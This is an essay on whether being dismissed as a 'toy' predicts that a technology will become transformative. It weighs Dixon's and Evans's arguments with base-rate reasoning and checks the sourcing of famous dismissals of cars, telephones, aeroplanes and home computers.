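# Do early toys predict transformative technologies? Analogies and capability trends in technology forecasting

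## What is the claim that big technologies start as toys?

Technology forecasting is the attempt to predict what a technology will be able to do and how widely people will use it. In a common dispute in the field, critics dismiss a new invention as a toy, and its defenders reply that people said the same about cars, telephones and aeroplanes. A toy, in this dispute, is a product that people judge, when it is new, to be good only for amusement or some other trivial use. An aircraft or a computer can be a toy in this sense, because the word describes people's judgment of a product rather than its technical class. The defenders' reply is the toy argument, which holds that a new technology may become important on the grounds that people also called earlier important technologies toys. By "important", defenders usually mean transformative, or changing how a large part of an economy or society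 works.

Much of the argument's current popularity comes from a short blog post that Chris Dixon, an American entrepreneur, wrote in January 2010. The full text also appears in Mediaite's *When Toys Disrupt*. Dixon wanted to explain why the list of leading internet companies had changed so much in ten years, even though the old leaders had kept building and buying products. His answer was that the old leaders miss the next big thing because it "always starts out being dismissed as a 'toy'".

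The reasoning behind the claim comes from Clayton Christensen, the business scholar who developed the theory of disruption. He observed that technologies tend to improve faster than users' needs grow. Early products "undershoot" those needs, in Dixon's word, and people laugh at them, but later versions catch up. For example, a hypothetical product that meets a tenth of what users need would catch up in about eleven years if it improved by 30 per cent a year while the need grew by 5 per cent. If it improved by only 5 per cent a year, it would never catch up. Dixon's example is the telephone, which at first carried a voice only a mile or two. Western Union, the leading telegraph company, declined to buy it because it could not see how businesses and railroads would use it. In Dixon's account, the company judged the device correctly but did not foresee how fast it would improve.

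Dixon did not claim that every toy becomes an important technology, and the same post suggests telling them apart by looking at "products as processes". He thought that improvement is weak when it depends on a designer adding features and strong when it comes from outside, as with cheaper microchips or more bandwidth, and that a disruptive product has to be designed to benefit from these outside changes. Users can also drive improvement. Judged as a finished product, Wikipedia in 2001 would have seemed very much a toy, but its design let good edits outpace vandalism day after day.

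The slogan spread more widely than the test. Techdirt's *The Next Big Innovation Will Start Out Looking Like A Toy* (2010) praised it within days as a good description of how people dismiss disruptive innovation. Some years later, the columnist Mathew Ingram applied it to Yo, an app that only sent the word "yo". After making fun of the app, he remembered that he had seen no potential in Twitter for at least a year, and asked who he was to judge. This is the toy argument in its simplest form, based on his mistake about Twitter rather than any evidence about Yo.

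Dixon later became more careful. In *Why the Next Big Thing Will Look Like a Toy* (2017), a video for the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, where he was by then a partner, "always" had become "often". In *A few common ways new technologies can be misunderstood* (2021), he proposed that people ask how fast a technology will improve instead of saying it "looks like a toy". In *The next big tech trend will start out looking like a toy*, an extract from his book *Read Write Own*, he conceded that some toys stay toys and applied the argument to blockchains, the shared ledgers behind cryptocurrencies. He left artificial intelligence out of the toy-like group because, he said, few people doubt its significance. His firm invests in blockchain projects, which gives him a reason to favor the argument, though it doesn't make him wrong.

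The argument can also be useful to an investor even if it is not a good forecast. Graham (2010), writing as a partner in the start-up investor Y Combinator, called it "a good sign" when other people dismiss a founder's work as a toy, and said that this made his firm especially likely to invest, provided that users already like the product and it is the sort of thing forum trolls would mock. He reasoned that the mockery is probably why everyone else has overlooked the idea. The rule is therefore partly a way to find neglected bargains. Someone who backs many start-ups can follow it, lose money on most of them and still profit overall from one enormous winner. A forecaster who has to put a probability on a single technology can't offset mistakes in this way.

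### Evans's answer

The technology analyst Benedict Evans argued in *Not even wrong* (2020) that dismissing a technology as a toy predicts nothing about its future, and neither does replying that people always say that. He called the two responses "a pair of equal and opposite fallacies". Aircraft, cars, telephones and personal computers did look like toys, he agreed, but so did plenty of things that never became anything more. To make the point, he borrowed a Carl Sagan joke whose full version says that people laughed at Columbus, Fulton and the Wright brothers, "But they also laughed at Bozo the clown", as quoted from *Broca's Brain* in Today in Science History's *Bozo Quotes*.

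Evans had already described how this argument goes in a 2017 essay with the same main title, *Not even wrong*. One person calls something a toy, and another answers that successful things often started that way. The critic replies that this is survivor bias and that this one really is a toy. The defender says nobody can know that, and someone asks whether technology is just a lottery. Evans thought the way to resolve this was to ask what people are claiming when they call something a toy. They mean either that it does not work (it is incomplete, impractical or too expensive) or that it would not matter even if it did. Both are predictions that the product, people's behaviour or what counts as important will stay the same. Such predictions need reasons, so the questions to ask are why the product would get better and why people would change what they do in order to use it.

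Such a theory can at least be proved wrong, as part of one of Evans's own was. In 2017 he saw no roadmap for voice interfaces to become general-purpose computing, because a machine that could answer any question would need general AI, which he thought was at least a few decades away. Chatbots that attempt nearly any question reached the public about five years later. He has since noticed that his test is harder to apply to them. In *AI eats the world*, Evans (2025) wrote that people knew the physical limits of what could happen the following year with personal computers, the web and smartphones, but do not know them with large language models.

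### Three claims in one slogan

"The next big thing starts out looking like a toy" can mean any of the following, and people slide from one to another without noticing:

- (a) Many transformative technologies once looked like toys.
- (b) Things that look like toys tend to become transformative.
- (c) The product now on sale is a poor guide to what the technology will do.

A forecaster would want claim (b), which looks forward from toys, rather than claim (a), which looks back from technologies that succeeded. An example that the organisational scholar Jerker Denrell gives his students shows how much the two claims can differ: all successful executives brush their teeth (Krakovsky, 2004). This is true, but nobody concludes that brushing makes people executives, because everyone knows that many people brush their teeth and never run a company. Hardly anyone knows, though, how many toys never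 became important technologies.

A reference class is the set of past cases a forecaster compares a new case to, and a base rate is the share of that class in which the outcome occurred. If, hypothetically, 5,000 new products came out over some period and 12 proved transformative, the base rate would be 0.24%.

| | Became transformative | Did not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critics called it a toy | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |
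| Critics did not | 2 | 3,998 | 4,000 |
| All products | 12 | 4,988 | 5,000 |

Here (a) is true, since critics laughed at 10 of the 12 winners. Claim (b) is false, since 99 toys in 100 came to nothing much. In the notation of probability, the toy argument confuses P(toy | transformative), which is 83 per cent, with P(transformative | toy), which is 1 per cent. Bayes' rule connects them:

P(transformative | toy) = P(toy | transformative) × P(transformative) ÷ P(toy)

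With the table's figures, that is 0.83 × 0.0024 ÷ 0.2, or about 0.01. A list of famous inventions that people once mocked helps estimate only the 0.83. It leaves out how rare transformative technologies are (0.0024) and how often critics call technologies toys (0.2).

The table also shows that Evans slightly overstated his case in calling the verdict worthless. In this imaginary world, a product called a toy is twenty times as likely to become transformative as one that nobody mocked (1 per cent against 0.05 per cent). The verdict therefore has some predictive value and favours the optimist, who will still be wrong 99 times in 100. It would be worthless only if critics mocked products in general exactly as often as they mocked the future winners, which here means five in every six. If they mocked the duds more often than the winners, being called a toy would be a bad sign. Neither Evans nor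 Dixon nor Graham counts how often critics actually mocked each group. Evans's objection therefore still holds in a weaker form, which is that neither remark is worth anything as a forecast until somebody has done the counting.

Counting is hard because the 990 are mostly out of sight. Survivorship bias is the error of drawing a lesson from successes alone because the failures have been forgotten. Denrell's paper, *Vicarious Learning, Undersampling of Failure, and the Myths of Management* (2003), deals with companies. The ones we can observe have survived a process that removed much of the original population, and books and the business press then concentrate on the successful survivors. Krakovsky explains that this makes risky strategies look good, because they lead to very high or very low performance and the firms with very low performance are no longer there to study. Denrell also found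 that people describe the same decision as visionary when it ends well and reckless when it ends badly. Something similar probably happens to toys. When a mocked product succeeds, the mockery becomes a famous anecdote, but when it fails, people remember only a bad product. *AI eats the world* (Evans, 2026) lists once-prominent names from the early web and the early mobile internet, among them Pointcast, VRML and WAP, to remind its audience how many ideas failed on platforms that succeeded.

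### The product and the technology

Claim (c) requires distinguishing capability, products and adoption, which the word "technology" often covers at once. Capability is what a technology can do, measured on a stated scale, such as the distance over which a telephone carries a voice. A product is a particular thing on sale, with a price, a design and an intended buyer. Adoption is the spread of the technology into use. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor draw nearly the same distinctions for artificial intelligence in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They separate new methods, which raise capability, from the products companies build on them and from the decisions of people and firms to use those products, and they expect each to move at its own speed. The economists Hall and Khan add, in *Adoption of New Technology* (2003), that a new technology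 can contribute to economic growth only once people use it widely, which depends on a long series of individual decisions in which people weigh uncertain benefits against uncertain costs. A technology can therefore gain capability for years before it transforms anything.

People can misjudge a technology from the product on sale, because that product combines the technology's current capability with someone's guess about its use. Edison thought sound recording would be good for sermons. A 1996 British advertisement presented the mobile phone as a better payphone for frequent travellers. Evans, who gives both examples, points out that a critic who asked how many people wanted recorded sermons would have missed the point, since the new capability was to record and replay any sound.

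If the present product is weak evidence of a technology's future, its faults are no reason to dismiss the technology, but they are no reason to believe in it either. The Wright Flyer flew a few hundred metres and the Bell Rocket Belt flew for 21 seconds, but only the Flyer led to a major technology. The sermons and the payphones are also examples picked after the event. For most of the things that stayed toys, the product on sale was an excellent guide to the future. A critic who always predicted that nothing would change would usually be right, but would be wrong about the few cases that people remember. Claim (c) rules out the present product as evidence and leaves forecasters with the base rate, if anyone knows it, and whatever they can learn about how fast the capability is rising.

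### Three kinds of toy

Graham gives the first microcomputers, planes and cars as examples of things people dismissed as toys. They had little else in common, and lists of such examples in this debate generally mix three kinds of case.

Some products are cheap playthings that people buy for fun. Video games are the clearest example, and Evans credits them with much of the development of the graphics chips that now run machine learning. The games worked, and people wanted them. Critics who called them trivial were judging the games, but the chips later became important in other fields. The early personal computer partly fits this category too. Dixon recalls that enthusiasts used it mainly to write games and tinker, before some of them produced the word processor and the spreadsheet.

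A rich person's toy is a different case, because it may already be useful to the few who can afford it. The car was what the History News Network calls "a rich man's toy" until Henry Ford introduced the cheap Model T in 1908. Price was the main barrier to wider use, so the figure to watch would have been the cost of a usable car.

Some serious products are also mocked as toys. The telephone was a business proposal, and by Dixon's account Western Union turned it down because it did too little for the company's existing customers. Price was not the main objection. The measures to track were distance and sound quality. Western Union was an established firm selling a rival service, so its dismissal is a different kind of evidence from a bystander laughing at a gadget.

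The choice of reference class depends on these differences. The rates at which luxury goods become cheap, business tools become good enough and amusements turn out to have another use may well be quite different, and a single base rate for "things people called toys" would average over them. When people call a new product a toy, it helps to know first whether they mean that it is frivolous, costs too much or does not work yet.

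## Were cars, telephones and aeroplanes dismissed as toys?

The toy argument rests on a few anecdotes about people dismissing famous inventions. The evidence is good for the car, which was a rich person's amusement for about ten years, and people said so at the time. The other anecdotes are weaker. Somebody made up the best-known dismissal of the telephone, the usual quotation about aeroplanes circulates without a source, and the man who supposedly saw no reason to have a computer at home later said he had meant something else.

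### What people did with early cars

In 1891 the American inventor John William Lambert offered a three-wheeled petrol vehicle for $550 and found no buyers. *User-made Immobilities* (Kanger and Schot, 2016), a study of how users shaped the spread of the car in the United States, reports that when cars began to sell, their owners usually came from the elite or the upper middle class. These owners mostly used their cars for racing, including speed-record attempts and long-distance runs, and for touring city parks and the countryside. The Automobile Club of America, founded in 1899, at first wanted to reserve motoring for its members.

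It was fair to call early cars playthings of the rich, because they were hard to use for much else. *The Road to the Model T* (Wells, 2007) describes the faults of each type. Electric cars went only about twenty-five miles between charges and did badly on hills. Steam cars needed pure water every twenty or thirty miles. Petrol cars coped with snow and mud, but they were noisy and smelly, stalled easily and often needed repair. Most cars also cost far more than an average American could pay.

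The description left out some practical uses, including the modest place electric vehicles had in business by 1900. A New York reporter's dispatch of 24 August 1899, available from the State Historical Society of Iowa as *The Marvelous Vogue of the Automobile*, mentions butchers' carts and cabs as well as ladies' carriages, and a contract for 4,200 electric vehicles worth more than $8 million. Kanger and Schot think that the luxury market was full by about 1904 or 1905, after which country doctors helped to bring the car to rural areas. The History News Network therefore dates the change a few years too late when it says the car stayed a rich man's toy until the Model T of 1908.

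Dated quotations in which an early critic uses the word "toy" or "plaything" are surprisingly hard to find. Kanger and Schot give "plaything of the rich" as a phrase used by the car's opponents, but their dated example comes from one of its promoters. In 1905 the president of a national motoring association said that "yesterday" the car had been "the plaything of the few", that it now served many, and that humanity would soon need it. A veteran General Motors inventor wrote of lifting the car from "the status of a rich man's toy" in a 1958 essay, now reprinted with The Saturday Evening Post's *Highways to Heaven* (1922). The word suited people in the industry because a humble start made the later success more impressive.

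Many people found the car ridiculous. Charles Duryea, who built some of the first American cars, recalled in the same magazine in 1931 that a well-known newspaper editor had refused a ride in 1895 because it would not suit his position. But other people were afraid of cars or angry about them, and some took them seriously enough to sabotage roads. Farmers ploughed up roads, buried rakes and saws in them and strung barbed wire between trees to stop drivers. Kanger and Schot report 13 violent incidents against drivers in New York City at the peak in 1904 and 1905.

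### What people expected of the car

The official count of American cars begins in 1900. The Federal Highway Administration's *State Motor Vehicle Registrations, by Years, 1900* (1997) gives 8,000 cars for that year, 77,400 for 1905 and 194,400 for 1908. The compilers warn that they had to make numerous estimates. Cain's *Motor vehicle registrations, by vehicle type* gives the same figures, rounded, so it does not independently confirm them.

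There is no official figure for the number of cars on the road in 1899. The magazine True West gives 4,000, without a source. Wells reports that thirty American manufacturers built 2,500 vehicles that year, but warns that early production counts are also unreliable. Still, 4,000 is believable. Wells's figures for 1900 add up to 4,192 new vehicles, and subtracting those from the 8,000 on the road leaves about 3,800 from earlier years, ignoring scrapped and exported cars.

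In that year a writer in the Literary Digest, an American weekly, predicted that the horseless carriage would "never come into as common use as the bicycle". True West, which quotes the line, puts the number of American bicycles at 10 million, or 2,500 for every car. True West's quotation leaves out some words from the middle of the sentence, so the original may have been more careful. The forecast was badly wrong, but this took many years to become clear. The country still had fewer than half a million cars in 1910 and did not pass 10 million until 1922.

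Thomas Edison, by contrast, expected cars to replace horses, but sooner than they did. In a November 1895 interview, transcribed on the motoring blog Just Car Guy as *an interview with Thomas A. Edison from the New York World newspaper* (2026), he said that the horse was "doomed" and that he expected the carriages and trucks of every large city to run on motors within "a short time". He thought that in ten years a motor vehicle would cost no more than a wagon and two horses cost in 1895. Ten years later, the United States had roughly one car for every thousand people. A 1918 photograph of central Washington still shows horses and cars in the same street.

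By the summer of 1899 Edison saw the horse as already displaced "in his mind's eye", according to the Edison Papers' catalogue notes on the Worcester Spy's *Progress of the Automobile* and the Providence Journal's *Automobile Possibilities*. The two notes are identical, so the articles probably carry the same forecast. Edison made it conditional on price, saying that a large market was waiting for a machine no more expensive than a carriage and team. That condition makes the forecast more useful than "the horse is doomed", because readers could compare the price of cars with that of a carriage and team.

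The New York reporter of August 1899 made predictions that could be quoted as examples of either foresight or foolishness. He called the car "an established factor of every-day life" when there were perhaps 4,000 in the country. He saw no reason "to chant an elegy of the horse", yet he predicted that horses would lose most of their work apart from ploughing and racing. He also predicted that people would keep bicycles only for sport and that every man would own a car, and he was close to right about private ownership. But he expected electric cars to take over, with coin-operated charging points in the streets, and he thought cities would become so quiet that nobody would need to go to the country for rest.

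The clearest dismissals came from horse dealers. Ghosts of DC's *In 1900, DC Horse Dealers Said the Automobile Was a Fad* reprints part of a Washington Post article of 14 May 1900, in which a dealer with thirty-five years in the trade said that the car would never much affect the horse market. He said that good carriage teams were fetching their best prices in fifty years, and that wars in Cuba, the Philippines and South Africa had raised demand for army horses. His colleagues admitted that fashionable people had taken up the car, but expected the noise and smell to put them off. The dealers were right that cars were noisy, smelly and owned mostly by fashionable people, but they wrongly assumed that neither the buyers nor the machine would change.

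The dealers also chose their evidence selectively. In July 1899, *The Horseless Carriage and The Farmer*, an editorial in Ontario's Waterford Star, reported that the average price of an American horse had fallen by about half. This and the dealer's statement may both have been true, since he was talking about the best animals and himself blamed electric trams for an earlier glut of horses. The editorial predicted that a completely horseless age would never come but that the common horse would have to leave the towns, and it advised farmers to raise fewer and better horses. The advice was sensible and didn't depend on knowing how far the car would spread.

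Wells comes closest to a fair sample of opinion, because he went through the magazine articles on cars that a periodical index listed for 1895 to 1908 and sampled the motor trade press heavily and at random. He sorts commentators into the "horse-minded", who compared the car to a horse, and the "mobility-minded", who compared it to every other way of getting about. Both groups contained pessimists, pragmatists and utopians. The most hopeful of the horse-minded predicted cities free of manure and the noise of horses, but few of them expected daily life to change much. A few of the mobility-minded foresaw cheap family cars, good public roads and leafy suburbs outside the cities.

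Commentators therefore did not agree that the car was a toy. Duryea remembered a "unanimous and intolerant public opinion" against the horseless carriage, but Edison gave his interview in the same year as the editor's refusal. Wells doesn't say what share of commentators belonged to each group, so it is unclear how strongly opinion leaned against the car.

### The bicycle analogy

Many of these people argued from the bicycle, the most recent example of a new personal vehicle. The Literary Digest's writer thought the car would not become as common as the bicycle, even if it succeeded. Edison expected the car to follow the bicycle's path. "The bicycle, which, 10 years ago, was a curiosity, is now a necessity", he said in 1895. The Washington horse dealers considered the bicycle a fad and thought the car would "not have as much permanency". The New York reporter thought the car would soon replace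 the bicycle.

After the American bicycle boom collapsed in 1897, comparisons between cars and bicycles became warnings. By 1906 Henry Ford had heard so often that the car industry would "go the way the bicycle went" that he answered the claim in a letter to a trade magazine. His grandson quoted the letter in The Saturday Evening Post seventy years later. Ford, who planned to build 20,000 small cars the following year, called the comparison unfair. He said the car might have begun as a luxury but was now an absolute necessity.

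Ford's statement was not true in 1906. About 106,000 cars were on American roads, most of them belonged to wealthy people, and millions of Americans had never seen one, as his grandson admitted. The grandson's best evidence that cars were a "necessity" was the San Francisco earthquake of that year, when 200 private cars carried the injured and moved the police. But Ford was right about the future, which the horse dealers got wrong even though they had described the present correctly.

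All of these people compared cars to bicycles, but each relied on a different fact. The number of bicycles in use suggested a limit on how many cars there would be, the speed of their rise suggested how quickly cars might spread, and the crash in sales suggested that the car market might crash too. The date also mattered, since Edison spoke during the bicycle boom and Ford's critics spoke after it. The crash ruined manufacturers, but if True West's figure is right, Americans still had 10 million bicycles two years later. An investor who said that cars would go the way of the bicycle could therefore have meant that carmakers would fail, while a transport planner who said the same could have meant that cars would stay in wide use. The comparison gave people in 1900 no way to choose among these facts. To choose, they needed some reason to think that cars would get cheaper and more reliable,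 and that reason would have left them little need for the comparison.

### The telephone memo and Orton's "toy"

The memo in which Western Union supposedly dismissed the telephone as "hardly more than a toy" is a fabrication. In the usual story, Alexander Graham Bell's side offered the company his patent for $100,000 in 1876, and a company committee replied with the memo, which also called the idea "idiotic on the face of it". Wondermark's *True Stuff*, which builds on research by Phil Lapsley, gives the evidence against it. People usually describe the memo as addressed to Chauncey Depew, the president of Western Union, but Depew never held that post. He was a lawyer for the Vanderbilt railroads and joined Western Union's board only in 1881. A search of newspapers from 1876 to 1900, and of other documents up to 1950, found no trace of the text.

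The memo seems to have first appeared in print in 1968, in a journal of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers. Richard Levine, who published it, told Lapsley in 2011 that he had combined two versions. One was already well known among Boston engineers, and he had seen a framed copy on an office wall. The other came from the files of a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Nobody knows where either version originated. An engineering magazine suggested in 1976 that the memo might have started as a joke, an honest attempt at reconstruction or a muddled memory of something that did happen to Depew.

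Late in 1876 Gardiner Hubbard, Bell's main backer and soon to be his father-in-law, offered Depew a one-sixth share in the telephone for $10,000. Depew asked his friend William Orton for advice. Orton was the president of Western Union and had a reputation as the country's leading electrical expert. In his 1924 memoir, Depew quotes Orton as saying that there is nothing in the patent, "nor is there anything in the scheme itself, except as a toy". Depew told the story again to a newspaper in 1926, adding that Orton had come to his house that night to talk him out of investing. Depew turned Hubbard down and later estimated that this had cost him at least $100 million.

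Depew was remembering a private conversation from almost fifty years earlier, and Orton had died in 1878. The two versions can't confirm each other, because both come from Depew. But the story reflects badly on him, and he used the word "toy" both times, so Orton probably did say something like it.

Orton may not have believed that the telephone was a toy. He hated Hubbard, who had brought an antitrust case against Western Union in 1868 and lobbied Congress to create a rival telegraph company under the postal service, and he did not want Hubbard to find money. In both of Depew's versions, Orton also said that Western Union owned the engineer Elisha Gray's competing patents and would take the business away from Bell if the invention had any value. (Wondermark dates the purchase of Gray's patent to 1877, so either Orton claimed it too early or Depew combined events from two different years.)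 Western Union took the telephone seriously enough that it then had Edison develop one and put his design into production. By 1878 Bell's side had to sue for patent infringement.

Dixon's claim that Western Union could not see how its customers would use the telephone is only partly right. Orton had built the company's profits on short commercial messages, and by then it could send up to four telegrams at once on a single wire, while the telephone had a short range and took up a whole line. Turning down Bell's patent also did not mean rejecting the telephone itself. The only evidence for the $100,000 offer is a recollection that Bell's assistant Thomas Watson published in 1915.

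Orton's remark is poor evidence that experts underestimate new inventions, because he was advising a possible investor in a rival's business while his own company was preparing to compete with it. A forecaster who had heard both the remark and the news about Gray's patents should have given more weight to the patents.

### The aeroplane and Foch

The standard quotation dismissing aeroplanes as toys is attributed to Ferdinand Foch, the French general who commanded the Allied armies at the end of the First World War. Quotewise's *Airplanes are interesting toys, but of no military value* gives no date or source for it. Great Aviation Quotes' *Air Power* has a different version, in which Foch says that aviation is "fine as a sport" but worthless "as an instrument of war". The editor dates this version to 1911 but cites no speech, letter or article for it, though he cites sources for many of the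 entries around it. QuoteProject, also without a source, credits Foch with roughly the opposite opinion, that aircraft would obviously be one of the great factors in the next war.

None of these collections traces the remark to a document, so its earliest source is still unknown. The two dismissive versions also differ slightly in meaning. Someone who calls flying a sport accepts that the machines fly and that people enjoy flying them, and doubts only their use in battle. The "toys" version makes a better anecdote but is less well sourced.

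General Douglas Haig supposedly told British officers in the summer of 1914 that only cavalry could get a commander information by reconnaissance, but this popular quotation is also hard to trace. Great Aviation Quotes found it in an Air Force Magazine article from 2000 and adds that the historian Andrew Whitmarsh considers its original source unclear.

Better evidence exists, but people quote it less. When Louis Blériot flew across the English Channel in July 1909, the New York Times ran the headline "Frenchman Proves Aeroplane No Toy", and its article described London editorials that made the same point. These denials suggest that some people had thought the aeroplane was a toy. In 1908 the Harvard astronomer William Pickering called it a "popular fallacy" that flying machines could drop dynamite on an enemy. Two years later the pilot Glenn Curtiss dropped imitation bombs on a mock battleship,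 and Scientific American published "The Myth of the Aeroplane Bomb", which called it the "wildest exaggeration" to say that aeroplanes would revolutionise naval warfare.

Not everyone dismissed aeroplanes at the time. Major Baden Baden-Powell, the president of Britain's Aeronautical Society, watched Wilbur Wright fly in France in 1908 and concluded that Wright had a power "which controls the fate of nations". Early in 1909, Winston Churchill wanted the British government to contact Wright. Wright himself had once been pessimistic about flight. In a 1908 speech quoted in Great Aviation Quotes' *Predictions*, he admitted that in 1901, two years before they flew, he had told his brother that men would not fly for fifty years.

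The doubters had good reasons, given the aircraft of the day. Boyne writes that the military planes of 1914 were mostly converted civil machines that could carry only the lightest weapons, with a gap of perhaps 20 to 40 miles an hour between stalling and top speed. He argues that they still influenced the war more than the thousands of better fighting aircraft of 1918 did, because their scouting led to the Battle of the Marne in September 1914. This is a strong claim that rests on Boyne's judgment rather than a measurement, but it explains how Pickering and the Scientific American writer could be right about bombs and wrong about military value. They were asking what an aeroplane could destroy, when its first important job was reconnaissance.

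### Olsen and the home computer

The famous remark "There is no reason for any individual to have a computer in his home" is attributed to Ken Olsen, who co-founded the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation. He supposedly said it in a 1977 talk to the World Future Society in Boston, and Time magazine supposedly printed it that year. Shapiro (2016), in *Kenneth Olsen Computer Quote*, a message to the American Dialect Society's mailing list, reported finding no record of the remark from around 1977, in Time or anywhere else. Another message in the thread traces its fame to a 1984 book, whose footnote credits the writer David Ahl in 1982.

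Olsen never denied saying something of the kind, but he explained that he had been talking about a central computer that ran the whole household. *There is no reason for any individual to have a computer* (2015) gives examples of what such a computer would do, such as switching the lights, setting the temperature, choosing the entertainment and even preparing meals. It also quotes Edgar Schein, who wrote in his 2003 history of the company that Olsen "did not object to the concept of a PC at all". Snopes accepts this reading and considers the usual quotation misleading without its context.

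Olsen's account is open to some doubt, because he gave it to Schein long after personal computers had succeeded, when he had every reason to prefer the kinder reading. The Centre for Computing History's *There is no reason anyone would want a computer in their home* offers a different explanation, that he wanted his staff to concentrate on the company's large computers. Goranson, in *Kenneth Olsen Computer Quote*, found a 1982 trade-magazine article in which Olsen was unenthusiastic about ordinary home computers, remarking that they are "in closets unused".

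The 1982 comment may also have been correct, since many early buyers probably did put their machines away once they ran out of things to do with them. Olsen doesn't call the computer a toy in any version of the story. He asks what a household would use it for, which was a reasonable question in 1977.

### Which dismissals hold up

| Dismissal | Earliest dated source | Standing | Was it fair to the product at the time? |
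|---|---|---|---|
| The car is a plaything of the few | Motoring association president, 1905 | Documented, but from a supporter looking back | Yes, for most cars until about 1905 |
| The car is a fad | Washington Post, 1900 | Documented, from horse dealers | Partly: it was fashionable, noisy and smelly |
| The car will never be as common as the bicycle | Literary Digest, 1899 | Known from a shortened quotation | Yes, cars were very rare |
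| Western Union's committee memo | Engineering journal, 1968 | Fabricated | Does not apply |
| Orton: the telephone is a toy | Depew's memoir, 1924 | Plausible, but one man's memory | Partly: short range, one call per line |
| Foch: aeroplanes are toys, or a sport | None cited | Doubtful | Largely, as weapons |
| Aeroplanes will not revolutionise naval war | Scientific American, 1910 | Documented | Yes, for the aircraft of 1910 |
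| Olsen: no reason for a home computer | Credited to Ahl, 1982 | Wording and meaning both doubtful | Depends on what he meant |

The most famous quotations have the weakest sources, probably because people repeat lines that are short and sound foolish, and retelling can easily make a line shorter and more foolish. The word "toy" appears in the fake memo, the unsourced version of Foch's remark and Depew's late memories. In the better sources from the time, doubters more often wrote of a fad, a fallacy or an exaggeration.

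The evidence supports a modest form of claim (a), that many transformative technologies once looked like toys. Some people treated early cars and aeroplanes as amusements, while others were alarmed by them or expected great things of them. The documented doubters mostly judged the machines of their day fairly, but wrongly predicted price and reliability, or which use would matter first. The optimists often described the present inaccurately, as Ford did in 1906, or got the date wrong, as Edison did in 1895. For many years, the number of cars on the road was closer to the pessimists' forecasts than to the optimists'.

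## How often does a toy become a transformative technology?

Nobody knows the rate, because nobody appears to have listed the technologies that critics called toys at launch and recorded what became of each one. We can't estimate it from the dismissals of cars, telephones and aeroplanes, since all three succeeded. Simple arithmetic shows how much the rate depends on the failures that such examples leave out, and studies of related questions give some idea of how often technologies fall short of high expectations.

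### What the failures do to the odds

As a hypothetical example, suppose that 1,000 new technologies appear, 10 of them become transformative, and 8 of those 10 looked like toys at first. Whether toys are worth watching depends on how many of the other 990 also looked like toys. Someone who collects anecdotes will find the 8 and may conclude from those alone that toys are worth watching.

| Toy-like technologies among the other 990 | Chance that a toy-like technology becomes transformative | Chance for one that did not look like a toy |
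|---|---|---|
| 72 | 8 in 80 (10%) | 2 in 920 (0.2%) |
| 300 | 8 in 308 (2.6%) | 2 in 692 (0.3%) |
| 792 | 8 in 800 (1%) | 2 in 200 (1%) |
| 900 | 8 in 908 (0.9%) | 2 in 92 (2.2%) |

The anecdotes are the same in every row, but a toy-like technology's chance of becoming transformative depends on how many of the others also looked like toys. If 300 did, the chance is 2.6 per cent, which is still poor but better than the base rate of 1 per cent. If 792 did, toys are as common among the others as among the winners (80 per cent of each), so looking like a toy has no predictive value. If 900 did, it is a slightly bad sign.

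Bayes' rule can also be written in terms of odds. The odds that a technology picked at random is transformative are 10 to 990. If it looks like a toy, we multiply those odds by the share of transformative technologies that looked like toys (80%) and divide by the share of the others that did (300 of 990, or 30.3%). This multiplies the odds by about 2.64, which gives 8 to 300.

For a toy-like technology to have even a 10 per cent chance, as in the top row, critics would have to mock 80 per cent of the winners and only about 7 per cent of everything else. Critics that consistent would be very good at distinguishing winners from other technologies, yet would wrongly dismiss most of the winners.

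The figure of 8 toy-like winners out of 10 is also doubtful, because the best-known dismissal of the telephone is a fabrication and Foch's remark about aeroplanes has no known source. If only 4 of the 10 winners had looked like toys, along with 300 of the others, the chance of a toy-like technology becoming transformative would fall to 4 in 304, or 1.3 per cent.

A researcher could measure the rate by taking every new product announced in one year of a trade magazine, looking up what reviewers wrote about each at the time, and following all of them for several decades. Wells's sample of early writing about the car is a partial model, though it covers only one technology, which succeeded. Searching for the word "toy" would not be enough, since doubters in 1900 more often used words like "fad" and "fallacy".

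### Forecasts of growth

Steven Schnaars, an American marketing scholar, studied the opposite mistake, expecting too much. For *Growth Market Forecasting Revisited* (1986), he and Conrad Berenson checked forecasts of growing markets that the business press had published in the 1960s and 1970s, and found that roughly half had failed. In *Megamistakes* (1989), whose subtitle calls rapid technological change a myth, Schnaars concluded that technology forecasters had usually been too optimistic because they were so taken with what a product could do that they did not ask whether buyers would find it worth the price.

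A success rate of around half is good for new markets and far higher than any rate in the invented example. But a market can grow without changing how an economy works, and business journalists probably wrote mostly about products that already had funding and customers.

The sample also can't show how often dismissals are wrong. Magazine editors print forecasts about products they expect to boom, which scholars can check twenty years later, but they usually print nothing about gadgets they think are silly. Over-optimism therefore leaves more evidence than over-pessimism, which may explain some of the imbalance Schnaars found. His work is a good reason to distrust published enthusiasm, but it doesn't show whether critics who laugh at new products are usually right.

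### Technologies on the hype cycle

Other evidence comes from the hype cycle, a chart of emerging technologies that the advisory firm Gartner has published since 1995. Gartner's analysts place each technology on a curve that climbs to a "peak of inflated expectations", drops into a "trough of disillusionment" and then rises to a "plateau of productivity", where use becomes mainstream. In these data, falling into the trough is the closest equivalent to being called a toy, because that is when people stop believing in a technology. The charts name each technology, so anyone can follow one from year to year.

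The investor Michael Mullany reviewed twenty years of hype cycle charts after a quick search turned up nobody who had. His article, republished in Machine Learning Times as *8 Lessons from 20 Years of Hype Cycles* (2016), covers more than 200 technologies, about 50 of which appeared on the chart for only one year. Among the 1995 entries, object-oriented programming, a way of organising software, became so common that people stopped noticing it. "Emergent computing" disappeared, and speech recognition, which had seemed almost ready, took decades longer.

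Mullany came to believe that the typical technology does not follow the curve. In a passage quoted by the cryptocurrency critic David Gerard, he says it seems to because of survivorship bias and because people unconsciously improve their memory of old predictions. *Worth Reading* (2020), a post on a networking blog, briefly summarises his lessons, including that many technologies just die. Another lesson, which favours the defenders of toys, is that nobody noticed some major technologies even as they were becoming mainstream.

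The Economist did a similar analysis in August 2024 for an article about fading enthusiasm for artificial intelligence. It estimated that perhaps a fifth of breakthrough technologies go through the whole sequence of excitement, disappointment and wide adoption. Many others spread without the slump. It also estimated that about six in ten technologies that enter the slump never recover.

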